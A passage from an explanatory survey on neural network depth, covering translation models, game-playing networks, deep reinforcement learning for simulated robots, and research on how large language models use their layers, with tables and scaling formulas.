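A transformer layer contains four weight matrices in sequence, so DINOv3 has about 160 in a row. That is close to ResNet-152's depth, although DINOv3 has more than 100 times as many parameters. Google's ViT-22B, from 2023, has 22 billion parameters and 48 layers, but only about 96 matrices in sequence, because each layer runs its attention and its small network in parallel. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 can also recognise images, but most of their developers do not publish the number of layers.

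## What did deeper networks achieve in translation and games?

The deepest translation networks had four layers in 2014 and a thousand in 2022, while some of the best-known results in games came from networks with two, five and thirteen layers. Controlled comparisons in both fields show that extra layers help, up to a point that depends on the task. Most record-setting systems also had more data, more computing power or, in board games, a search through possible moves, so their results alone don't show how much depth contributed.

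### Stacked recurrent networks

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French with two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converted the English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, and the decoder generated the French sentence from that list, one word at a time. Each LSTM had four layers, and every added layer lowered perplexity by nearly 10 per cent.

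Sutskever and colleagues suggest that the gain may have come from the larger hidden state. Each layer stores 2,000 numbers, so going from one layer to four also quadrupled how many numbers the network could use to represent a sentence. They do not report results for a one-layer network with four times the storage, which would have separated the effect of depth from that of hidden state size. They also found that reversing the order of the English words cut perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7, about as much as adding two layers. Reversal puts the first English words next to the first French ones, which makes their connection easier to learn.

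Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A single network scored 30.6 and a group of five scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for an older system that assembled translations from a table of phrases.

Google's 2016 translation system had eight layers in each LSTM. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that plain stacks worked well with four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections. In side-by-side human comparisons, the new system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based one. But it also split rare words into pieces, let the decoder look back at every position of the source sentence and used a better method of choosing the final wording, so the 60 per cent reflects the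 whole redesign rather than depth alone. Wu and colleagues also trained the network directly to raise its BLEU score. The score rose but human judges saw no improvement, so a small difference in BLEU may not reflect a difference in translation quality.

### Six layers of attention

A recurrent layer needs 30 steps in sequence to read a 30-word sentence, because each step uses the result of the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation network that processes all the words of the source sentence at once in each layer. With about the same training compute as Google's LSTM system, the larger version scored 28.4 on English to German, compared with 24.6 for Google's. A smaller version scored 27.3 with a seventh of the compute. The transformer had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, fewer than Google's system,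 so the improvement came from the kind of layer rather than from added depth.

Vaswani and colleagues then varied the smaller version and trained each variant for the same number of steps:

| Layers in encoder and decoder | Other change | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | – | 36 | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 4 + 4 | – | 50 | 5.19 | 25.3 |
| 6 + 6 | – | 65 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
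| 8 + 8 | – | 80 | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| 6 + 6 | Small networks twice as wide inside | 90 | 4.75 | 26.2 |
| 6 + 6 | Residual stream twice as wide | 168 | 4.66 | 26.0 |

Going from two layers to four in each half of the network added 1.6 points, and going from six to eight added nothing. A wider six-layer version, with only slightly more parameters than the eight-layer version, did better on both measures. The deeper variants also used more compute per step, which, if anything, favored them in the comparison.

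### From twelve layers to a thousand

One possible reason for the early plateau was that deep transformers were hard to train. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *DeepNet*, traced the failures to excessively large changes in the network's output during the first training steps. Their method gives the residual stream more weight relative to each layer's output, and starts with smaller weights inside the layers. On English to German, they compared it with the more stable pre-norm design:

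| Layers in encoder and decoder | Pre-norm BLEU | DeepNet BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| 18 + 18 | 28.1 | 28.8 |
| 50 + 50 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| 100 + 100 | 27.4 | 28.9 |

Increasing the depth from 12 layers to 36 gained a point, but going from 36 to 200 gained almost nothing, even though DeepNet trained without trouble. Difficulty in training was therefore not the only limit on what extra depth could gain for this language pair and this amount of data.

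Translating between English and 99 other languages left more room for improvement. The first three rows here are earlier networks that Hongyu Wang and colleagues used for comparison:

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 12 | 133 million | 24.5 |
| Earlier design | 24 | 173 million | 26.2 |
| Earlier design | 48 | 254 million | 27.7 |
| DeepNet | 200 | 863 million | 31.1 |
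| DeepNet | 1,000 | 3.8 billion | 32.1 |

The DeepNet results roughly follow BLEU = A·log(d) + B, where d is the number of layers and A and B are constants. Each doubling of depth therefore adds the same number of BLEU points, so each further layer adds less. The last increase in depth multiplied the layers by five and the parameters by more than four, and gained one point. The experiment does not compare depth with width, since every added layer also added parameters.

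In a second comparison, the deeper network scored higher despite having fewer parameters. A 200-layer DeepNet with 3.2 billion parameters scored 18.6 on a test covering 7,482 translation directions, while M2M-100, a 48-layer network with up to 12 billion parameters, scored 13.6. Better training data might explain the result, because Hongyu Wang and colleagues assembled their own collection of 12 billion sentence pairs to train DeepNet.

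### Deep encoder, shallow decoder

Layers also cost different amounts of time in different places. The encoder processes the source sentence once, but the decoder runs again for every word it writes. With E encoder layers, D decoder layers and N output words, the number of layer passes that must happen in sequence is about

E + D·N

For a 25-word translation, six layers in each half need 156 passes, while twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer need only 37.

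Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, tested both arrangements in seven translation directions. In six of them, the network with a single decoder layer beat the balanced network or scored within 0.4 BLEU points of it. From English to Romanian, it scored 0.8 points lower. It was typically 2.5 to 2.9 times as fast when translating one sentence at a time, and up to twice as fast on large batches. A decoder layer has about 30 per cent more parameters than an encoder layer, so the two networks were almost the same size.

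Reducing the decoder to one layer while keeping six encoder layers lowered the English-to-German score from 28.3 to 27.4, and adding six more encoder layers made up the loss. All these networks learned from a larger network's translations, much as Ba and Caruana's shallow networks copied deep ones. When Kasai and colleagues trained on human translations instead, the arrangement with one decoder layer scored 26.9 and the balanced one 27.4.

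One decoder layer is probably enough because the decoder takes the words it has already produced as input. Kasai and colleagues also tested decoders that produce all the words at once and then revise them. The score of one of these, DisCo, fell from 27.4 to 26.8 when they moved its decoder layers to the encoder. They then rearranged the English words into German order before training. This helped DisCo more with one decoder layer (4.8 points) than with six (3.6 points), while ordinary decoders gained 4.3 points either way. Some of DisCo's decoder layers had apparently been determining the word order, which an ordinary decoder can do one word at a time.

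### Which systems lead now

General-purpose language models have overtaken dedicated translation networks. WMT, an annual conference with a translation contest, evaluated 60 systems in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. Dranch (2025), a co-author of the contest report, writes in a summary, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, that dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task.

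Automatic scores can rank the wrong system first. In 2025 they ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the best systems. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submission instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the resulting data.

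*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking made before those human results. It puts the general-purpose systems Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked above all of these. The ranking is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

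### Backgammon with one hidden layer

A program that learns a game can produce its own training data by playing. Gerald Tesauro of IBM used this approach in TD-Gammon, a 1992 backgammon program whose network had a single hidden layer of 40 to 80 units. The network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the program chose the move that led to the highest estimate.

TD stands for temporal difference. If V(s) is the network's estimate for position s, training moves V(s) towards V(s′), the estimate for the position after the next move. At the end of the game, training moves the estimate towards the actual result instead. For example, if the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after a move, training raises the earlier estimate a little. Information about who won gradually spreads back from the end of the game to earlier positions.

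With suitable inputs, a network of depth two was enough for near-expert play in backgammon. After 1.5 million games against itself, version 2.1 of Tesauro's TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. The program also had inputs that Tesauro had designed from knowledge of backgammon, and it looked two moves ahead. Tesauro thought that the game itself helped, because the dice lead the program into many different positions and make the chance of winning change fairly smoothly from one position to the next.

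### Atari games from pixels

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They trained a separate network for each game, all with the same five-layer design of three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. In 29 games, the network scored more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score.

Temporal-difference learning with a deep network was unstable, so they added two measures. Experience replay stores past moves and trains on random samples of them, so that successive training examples are less alike. A separate target network, which the program updates only occasionally, supplies the estimates that training aims for. Mnih and colleagues tested what these measures and the deep network contributed in five games:

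| Game | Five layers with both measures | Five layers with neither | One linear layer with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 3 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 29 | 62 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 1,453 | 2,347 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 276 | 657 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 302 | 301 |

The deep network scored far higher than the linear one when both had the stabilising measures. Without them, the deep network did not meaningfully outperform the linear one in any of these games, and it did worse in three. The comparison shows the benefit of using a multilayer convolutional network instead of a linear function, but it does not show whether five layers are better than three.

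### Depth and search in Go

Go provides better evidence about depth. In 2014, Chris Maddison and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict the moves of strong human players. They kept 128 filters in each layer and changed the number of layers. They also had the networks play against GNU Go, a conventional program:

| Layers | Moves predicted correctly | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
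| 3 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The deeper networks also had more parameters. But the networks played without search, so the improvement had to come from the networks themselves.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, combined several networks with search. Its 13-layer policy network learned from 30 million human positions and predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly. During a game, the policy network suggested promising moves, and a second network and quick simulated games judged the positions that followed. In David Silver and colleagues' tests on a single machine, the policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the complete program had one of 2,890. Elo ratings predict results from the difference Δ between two players:

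expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of games, and a lead of 600 to about 97 per cent.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without any human games. Its single network both suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Silver and colleagues found, on a fixed set of games, that replacing a plain convolutional network with a residual one raised the rating by over 600 points. The residual network also had 39 convolutional layers in its main stack, compared with 12 in the plain one, so the gain came from residual connections and depth together. Using one network for both tasks instead of two added about another 600 points with no extra layers.

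AlphaGo Zero had a 20-block version and a 40-block version, with 39 and 79 layers respectively, not counting the output branches. The smaller one won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The larger one won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger later version. But the larger network trained for 40 days instead of three, on 29 million games instead of 4.9 million, so these results don't show what doubling the depth achieved.

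The contribution of search during play is much clearer:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points, which means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Still, the network playing each move from a single pass was rated just 89 points below the version that beat Fan Hui, which did use search.

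Search also helped to create the network's strength. For every position in its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations and recorded how often the search chose each move. If π is the list of those shares, p the network's own move probabilities, z the game's result and v the network's prediction of it, training reduced

(z − v)² − Σ πᵢ log pᵢ

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learned to predict the outcome of a search in one pass, and the next search started from a better network. The 2,130 points therefore leave out what search contributed during training.

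The source of the training data also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Both networks had the same depth, so depth cannot explain the difference.

### A thousand layers for simulated robots

Outside board games, most networks in reinforcement learning have remained shallow, typically with two to five layers when the input is a list of positions and speeds rather than an image. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues increased the depth from 4 to as many as 1,024 layers. Their simulated robots had to reach a given goal, such as a place in a maze, without demonstrations or any reward for partial progress.

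They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which turns the task into a matching problem. One network converts a situation s and an action a into a list of numbers, and another converts a goal g into a list of the same length. The score f(s, a, g) is higher the closer the two lists are. For each recorded situation, training compares the state gᵢ that the robot later reached with states gⱼ from other attempts, and lowers

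−log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

With 512 candidate states, random guessing gives a loss of about 6.2, and a perfect match brings it close to zero. These two networks form the critic. A third network, the actor, learns to choose actions that score highly for the desired goal. Kevin Wang and colleagues deepened all three together, using residual connections, normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish.

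They tested ten tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The results are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm, hard pushing | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
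| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Kevin Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2-fold to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network hardly ever reached the goal. In the humanoid's big maze, performance improved more than a thousandfold, but the robot still spent 94 per cent of the time away from its goal.

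Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers in the ant's big maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U maze. On open ground, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal with a 4-layer network, but walked upright with 16 layers. In the U maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall. The jumps may be abrupt partly because the score doesn't improve when the humanoid walks better but still fails to reach the goal.

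Results in the U maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers. At that depth the actor's loss exploded at the start of training, so the actor had 512 layers and only the critic's networks had 1,024. Training took 134 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for 4 layers.

Adding layers also helped more than widening them in the three tasks where Kevin Wang and colleagues compared the two. An 8-layer network of width 256 beat every wider 4-layer network, up to a width of 2,048, even though the wider networks had more parameters. The widest had about 35 million, while even a 32-layer network of width 256 has only about 2 million.

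A deeper network might do better only because it explores more and so collects better data. In a test of this, one network, the collector, controlled the robot while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its recordings. The deep learner clearly beat the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped both in collecting useful data and in learning from it.

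Deeper networks were also better at reaching goals farther away than those in training. In one maze, the networks trained only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart. The 4-layer network could reach only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest, which required crossing the maze's full 6-unit span.

These gains depend heavily on the training method. Three standard methods based on temporal differences, the principle behind TD-Gammon and the Atari networks, gained nothing or got worse beyond four layers. Kevin Wang and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning may benefit more from depth because it is a form of classification. Removing normalisation or replacing Swish with ReLU also made the deep networks much worse. When the networks learned from fixed recordings instead of exploring, increasing depth from 4 layers to 64 sharply lowered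 performance in two of three tasks and slightly improved it in the third.

The deep network was also not always the best choice. In the humanoid's two mazes, the 64-layer version did not surpass SAC, a temporal-difference method with a network of ordinary size. It did surpass SAC on open ground, but it needed 6.4 hours of training to pass the level SAC reached in half an hour.

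## Do large language models use all their layers?

Large open language models have roughly 50 to 130 layers. To find out whether a trained model needs all of them, researchers delete layers, measure what each one adds, and compare models of different depths. In the models they have studied, nearly every layer affects the prediction of the next word, but layers in the second half build very little on one another's results. Adding layers still lowers the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This pattern suggests that many layers make similar estimates whose errors average out.

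### Deleting layers

A transformer can survive the loss of a layer because the residual stream still carries the signal past the gap. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of layers that changed the direction of the stream least. If x enters the block and x′ leaves it, they measured

d = (1/π) · arccos(x·x′ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖))

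which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1/2 if they are perpendicular. They deleted the block with the smallest d, then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text to repair the mismatch at the cut.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed almost level up to a threshold and then fell to the level of guessing:

| Models | Share of layers deleted when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
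| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, so it could lose nearly 40 of them. The most expendable blocks were usually deep in the network, but not at the very end, because the last layer changes the stream a lot.

Deleting any layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for calculating with knowledge than for storing it. They also considered whether errors build up over long answers, but MMLU scores held steady as they deleted layers, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. That test is weak, since writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's score from about 69 to 43 per cent. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that deleting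 layers harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from reasoning at greater length. Layers that look useless on a multiple-choice test can therefore still be needed for other tasks.

### What each layer adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, left the model whole and measured its layers one by one. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems, and added secondary analyses of Qwen 3. If h is the stream entering a layer, a the output of its attention and m the output of its small network, the layer's relative contribution is

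‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. Most layers before this drop partly cancel what is already in the stream, and most later layers reinforce it. The curse of depth, the fading influence of late layers as the stream grows, predicts a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop.

A small contribution can still matter, so Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers. They ran each prompt twice, the second time without layer s, and compared what every later layer l added:

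‖Δ_l − Δ̄_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

Here Δ_l is layer l's normal contribution and Δ̄_l is its contribution when layer s is skipped. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed their contributions much less but affected the model's output about as much. The later layers are therefore useful, but they work largely independently of one another.

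In a further test, the researchers skipped a layer only for the early tokens of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a layer's result for one token can reach other tokens only through the attention of later layers. The last layer therefore can't influence later tokens except through the word the model outputs. But this limit tightens gradually towards the end of the network, whereas the measured influence drops near the middle.

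The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. These early predictions begin to resemble the final one around the network's midpoint, so the second half seems mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective depth of roughly half its 80 layers, if effective depth means the number of layers whose results measurably affect later computation.

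### A deeper model as a stretched copy

If a deep model computes things that a shallow one cannot, its extra layers should contain results that are hard to predict from the shallow model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deep model's stream from the shallow model's on the same text.

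The best matches were between layers at the same relative position. For example, layer 14, halfway through the shallow model, matched layer 24, halfway through the deep one. If the deep model had repeated the shallow one's work and then done new computation, its layer 14 would have matched the shallow model's layer 14, and its last 20 layers would have had no good match. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

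This is good evidence about the order of the computation, but weaker evidence that the deeper model does nothing new. The maps were imperfect, and what they failed to predict could include computations that only the deeper model performs. The two models also differ in width.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solved a problem in stages would need more layers for a problem with more stages. To check this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

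depth score = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. In sums with several terms, Llama 3.1 8B used all the terms until about the middle of the network. If it had added them up one after another, the later terms would have stayed important for longer.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They found the layer where contributions switch from cancelling the stream to reinforcing it, and expressed its position as a share of all the layers. The last column instead uses a logit-lens measure, which finds the layer where the gap between the early and final predictions has fallen below half its maximum.

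| Model (instruction-tuned) | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | GSM8K, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 71% | 82% |
| 7B | 28 | 64% | 75% | 68% | 93% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 69% | 65% | 88% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 69% | 92% |

The share of layers that are effective barely changes with model size, so larger models have more effective layers but also more ineffective ones. The share is slightly lower on AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, than on GSM8K, even though AIME is much harder. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use a larger share either, so their better results probably come from the longer text.

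These percentages give only a rough idea of how much depth goes unused. The two measures differ by up to 19 points on the same problems. Hu and colleagues call the logit-lens measures somewhat unstable, and one reasoning model's share was 7 per cent on GSM8K and 89 per cent on AIME. All four models in the table have lower shares on HellaSwag than on GSM8K, so the kind of task may have some effect even if difficulty does not.

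Depth use varies much more from token to token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In two models with 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at nearly layer 20. When the answer to a factual question had three tokens, Pythia-6.9B settled on the first around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

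Early layers tend to guess common words whatever the text, so some of these guesses can be right by luck. At Pythia's first layer, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions. But lucky early guesses do not explain the order, because it stayed the same when Gupta and colleagues used the last time a word became the top prediction instead of the first.

While the model answered an MMLU question, they also replaced its stream at one layer with the stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still chose A, B, C or D after a replacement in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in a late layer. Evidently, the earlier layers had determined which answers were possible, and the later layers selected one.

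These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues because the answer to a hard problem contains many easy tokens. The average number of layers needed per token can therefore stay level over a whole problem, even when individual tokens need very different numbers of layers.

### Three accounts of what layers do

Researchers have proposed three explanations of how a residual network uses its layers:

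- **Composing features.** Each layer combines the results of earlier layers into something more abstract, as in the theory of compositional functions.
- **Tracing a smooth path.** The layers are small steps along a curve from input to answer, and more layers follow the curve more closely.
- **Averaging.** Many layers estimate roughly the same thing, and their errors partly cancel.

The averaging account goes back to Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Two residual blocks compute

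y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

so a signal can pass through both blocks, either one or neither. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ such routes. Deleting one block from a 54-block image network removes half the routes, but barely affected its accuracy unless the block also changed the image resolution. Deleting any layer from a network without residual connections reduced it to guessing. Deleting ten blocks left about a thousandth of the routes and an error of around 20 per cent, about three times the usual figure for such a network. During training, most of the gradient in this 110-layer network came through routes only 10 to 34 layers long.

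The routes share the same blocks, so they are not independent estimates, and counting them exaggerates how much averaging takes place. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers a more direct test, using a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block and the same number of parameters as a 110-layer residual network. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42 per cent, compared with 6.37 and 6.61 per cent for two 110-layer designs. On that task, arranging the computations in parallel worked about as well as arranging them in sequence.

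In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the three accounts in language models. If layers mainly composed features, a deeper model should share its early layers with a shallower one and then add new stages. Under the other two accounts, each layer should change its input less as the number of layers grows.

Researchers measured how far each layer turned the residual stream in Pythia, a family of open models. The first and last layers turned it by large angles, however many layers the model had. The layers between them made small turns, and the average turn shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In the 410-million-parameter model, 99.6 per cent of tokens showed this pattern, and most of the exceptions seemed to be the first tokens of documents. This is evidence that the middle layers do not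 mainly perform composition. Consecutive steps also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, whereas steps along a smooth path would line up.

### The inverse-depth loss law

Liu and colleagues split the parameter term of the Chinchilla loss formula into separate terms for width m and depth ℓ:

loss = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

D is the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that remains at any scale. They fitted the formula to about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla study and obtained

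α_m = 0.98 ± 0.08, α_ℓ = 1.2 ± 0.3, α_D = 0.30 ± 0.01

The predictions were off by 0.4 per cent on average. The depth exponent is the least certain of the three, with a range of 0.9 to 1.5. Doubling the layers would remove 46 per cent of the depth term at the low end and 65 per cent at the high end. With an exponent of 1, doubling the layers would halve the term, so going from 10 layers to 20 would lower the loss six times as much as going from 60 to 120.

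Averaging predicts an exponent of 1. Suppose each of the ℓ layers contributes a fraction 1/ℓ of its own estimate of the same target, and layer k's estimate is off by e_k. The total error is then

e = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_ℓ) / ℓ

If the errors have mean zero and mean square v and are independent, the products of different errors average to zero, which leaves

average of e² = (ℓ·v)/ℓ² = v/ℓ

The typical error therefore shrinks as 1/√ℓ. The loss is lowest when e = 0 and, near that minimum, rises with the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. With four times as many layers, the typical error halves and the extra loss falls to a quarter.

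The smooth-path account gives a different exponent. Replacing a curve with ℓ straight steps causes an error of about 1/ℓ² per step. If these errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), and squaring gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues checked this in small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent approached 3 when the imitated network's layers were identical, which makes its path smooth, and stayed near 1 when they were independent.

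But the smooth networks also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and they kept it much longer when the correct answers were nearly certain. Real language models often predict words that are nearly certain, so the exponent alone does not rule out a smooth path in a model that is not fully trained. The case for averaging also depends on consecutive steps having unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed the loss formula rather than deriving it, and that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

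### Attention as a possible cause

Averaging helps only if the layers make similar estimates with different errors. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, suggest why attention might lead layers to do this. They trained simplified transformers to label a new input from labelled examples in the same context. The right answer was the label of the best-matching example in the easy task, and the average of the two closest examples' labels in the hard one.

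Ordinary attention takes the exponential of each matching score and divides by the total, so it can put nearly all its weight on one example. Linear attention uses the scores directly and cannot fully ignore irrelevant examples. On the easy task, ordinary attention needed only one layer. On the hard task, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, but ordinary attention kept improving with depth. The part of its loss that depth could remove shrank roughly as 1/ℓ.

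The hard task requires weights of exactly one half on two examples and zero on the rest, which a smooth function of the scores can't reliably produce. Each layer gets close and misses a little differently. If A is the average squared error of a single layer's estimate and C the average product of two different layers' errors, expanding the square of the total error gives

loss = [ℓ·A + ℓ(ℓ − 1)·C] / ℓ² = C + (A − C)/ℓ

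Adding layers averages out the differences between them, but it doesn't reduce C, the part of the error that all layers share. If A = 10 and C = 2, the loss is 10 with one layer, 3 with eight and 2.125 with 64.

Part of this result comes from the design. In the main experiments, every layer worked on the same unchanged examples and added 1/ℓ of its output, so the network averaged the layers' outputs from the start. The layers did learn to focus on the same examples while making different errors. Zirui Peng and colleagues found similar signs in versions closer to standard transformers, but say the mechanism may not operate in full language models. They also suggest that looped transformers, which reuse the same layers, might get much of the benefit with fewer parameters.

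### Evidence that layers build on one another

Layers must do more than averaging. Several studies, including Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), have traced mechanisms that span multiple layers. Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer depended directly on the earlier one's result.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of evidence can be reconciled, because layers may form groups that have different functions and average their errors within each group. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" after scrambling the name of the building, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the correct stream at one token and one layer at a time. Two groups of layers helped bring the answer back, an earlier group that processed the building's name and a later group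 that processed the word "downtown". A model with a few such stages would pass most tests for composition within its first layers, and extra layers would mainly enlarge the groups.

The best evidence that reasoning benefits from depth comes from models trained only on artificial problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school-style problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The problems had too many kinds of solution to memorise, and the test problems could need more steps than any in training. A 16-layer model of width 576 solved harder problems than a 4-layer model of width 1,920, although the wide model was twice as large.

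Depth helped even though the models wrote out every step of the calculation. A model has to work out which quantities it needs before it writes the first step. If a model must find *a*, which depends on *b*, which depends on *c*, the solution should start with *c* and ignore an unrelated *d*. Following that chain takes several sequential operations that do not appear in the written solution. Ye and colleagues read the model's internal values and found that it had identified the necessary quantities before it began to write.

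The study compares models with 4 and 16 layers, so it can't show whether a model with 120 layers reasons better than one with 60. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their results apply directly to models like GPT-4. The study does show that it can be misleading to judge a model's shape by loss alone, which is how the 2020 scaling study found little difference between wide and deep models.

The training text may be one reason large models do not use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics from scratch and found that they used deeper layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models did not also have to predict the questions, whose wording is unpredictable. The researchers examined only four examples, but the result suggests that transformers need not have the fixed pattern found in Llama.

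### Are current models too deep?

With a fixed number of parameters, more layers mean narrower ones. The best balance depends on how quickly the benefit of adding layers diminishes. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, derived a rule that depth should grow only with the logarithm of width, so each doubling of the width requires the same number of extra layers. Such a rule follows if the loss due to limited depth shrinks exponentially as layers are added, because a much wider model then needs only a few more layers.

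The inverse-depth law gives different advice. With both exponents equal to 1 and the number of parameters proportional to m²ℓ, the loss is lowest when

ℓ = 2(c_ℓ/c_m)·m

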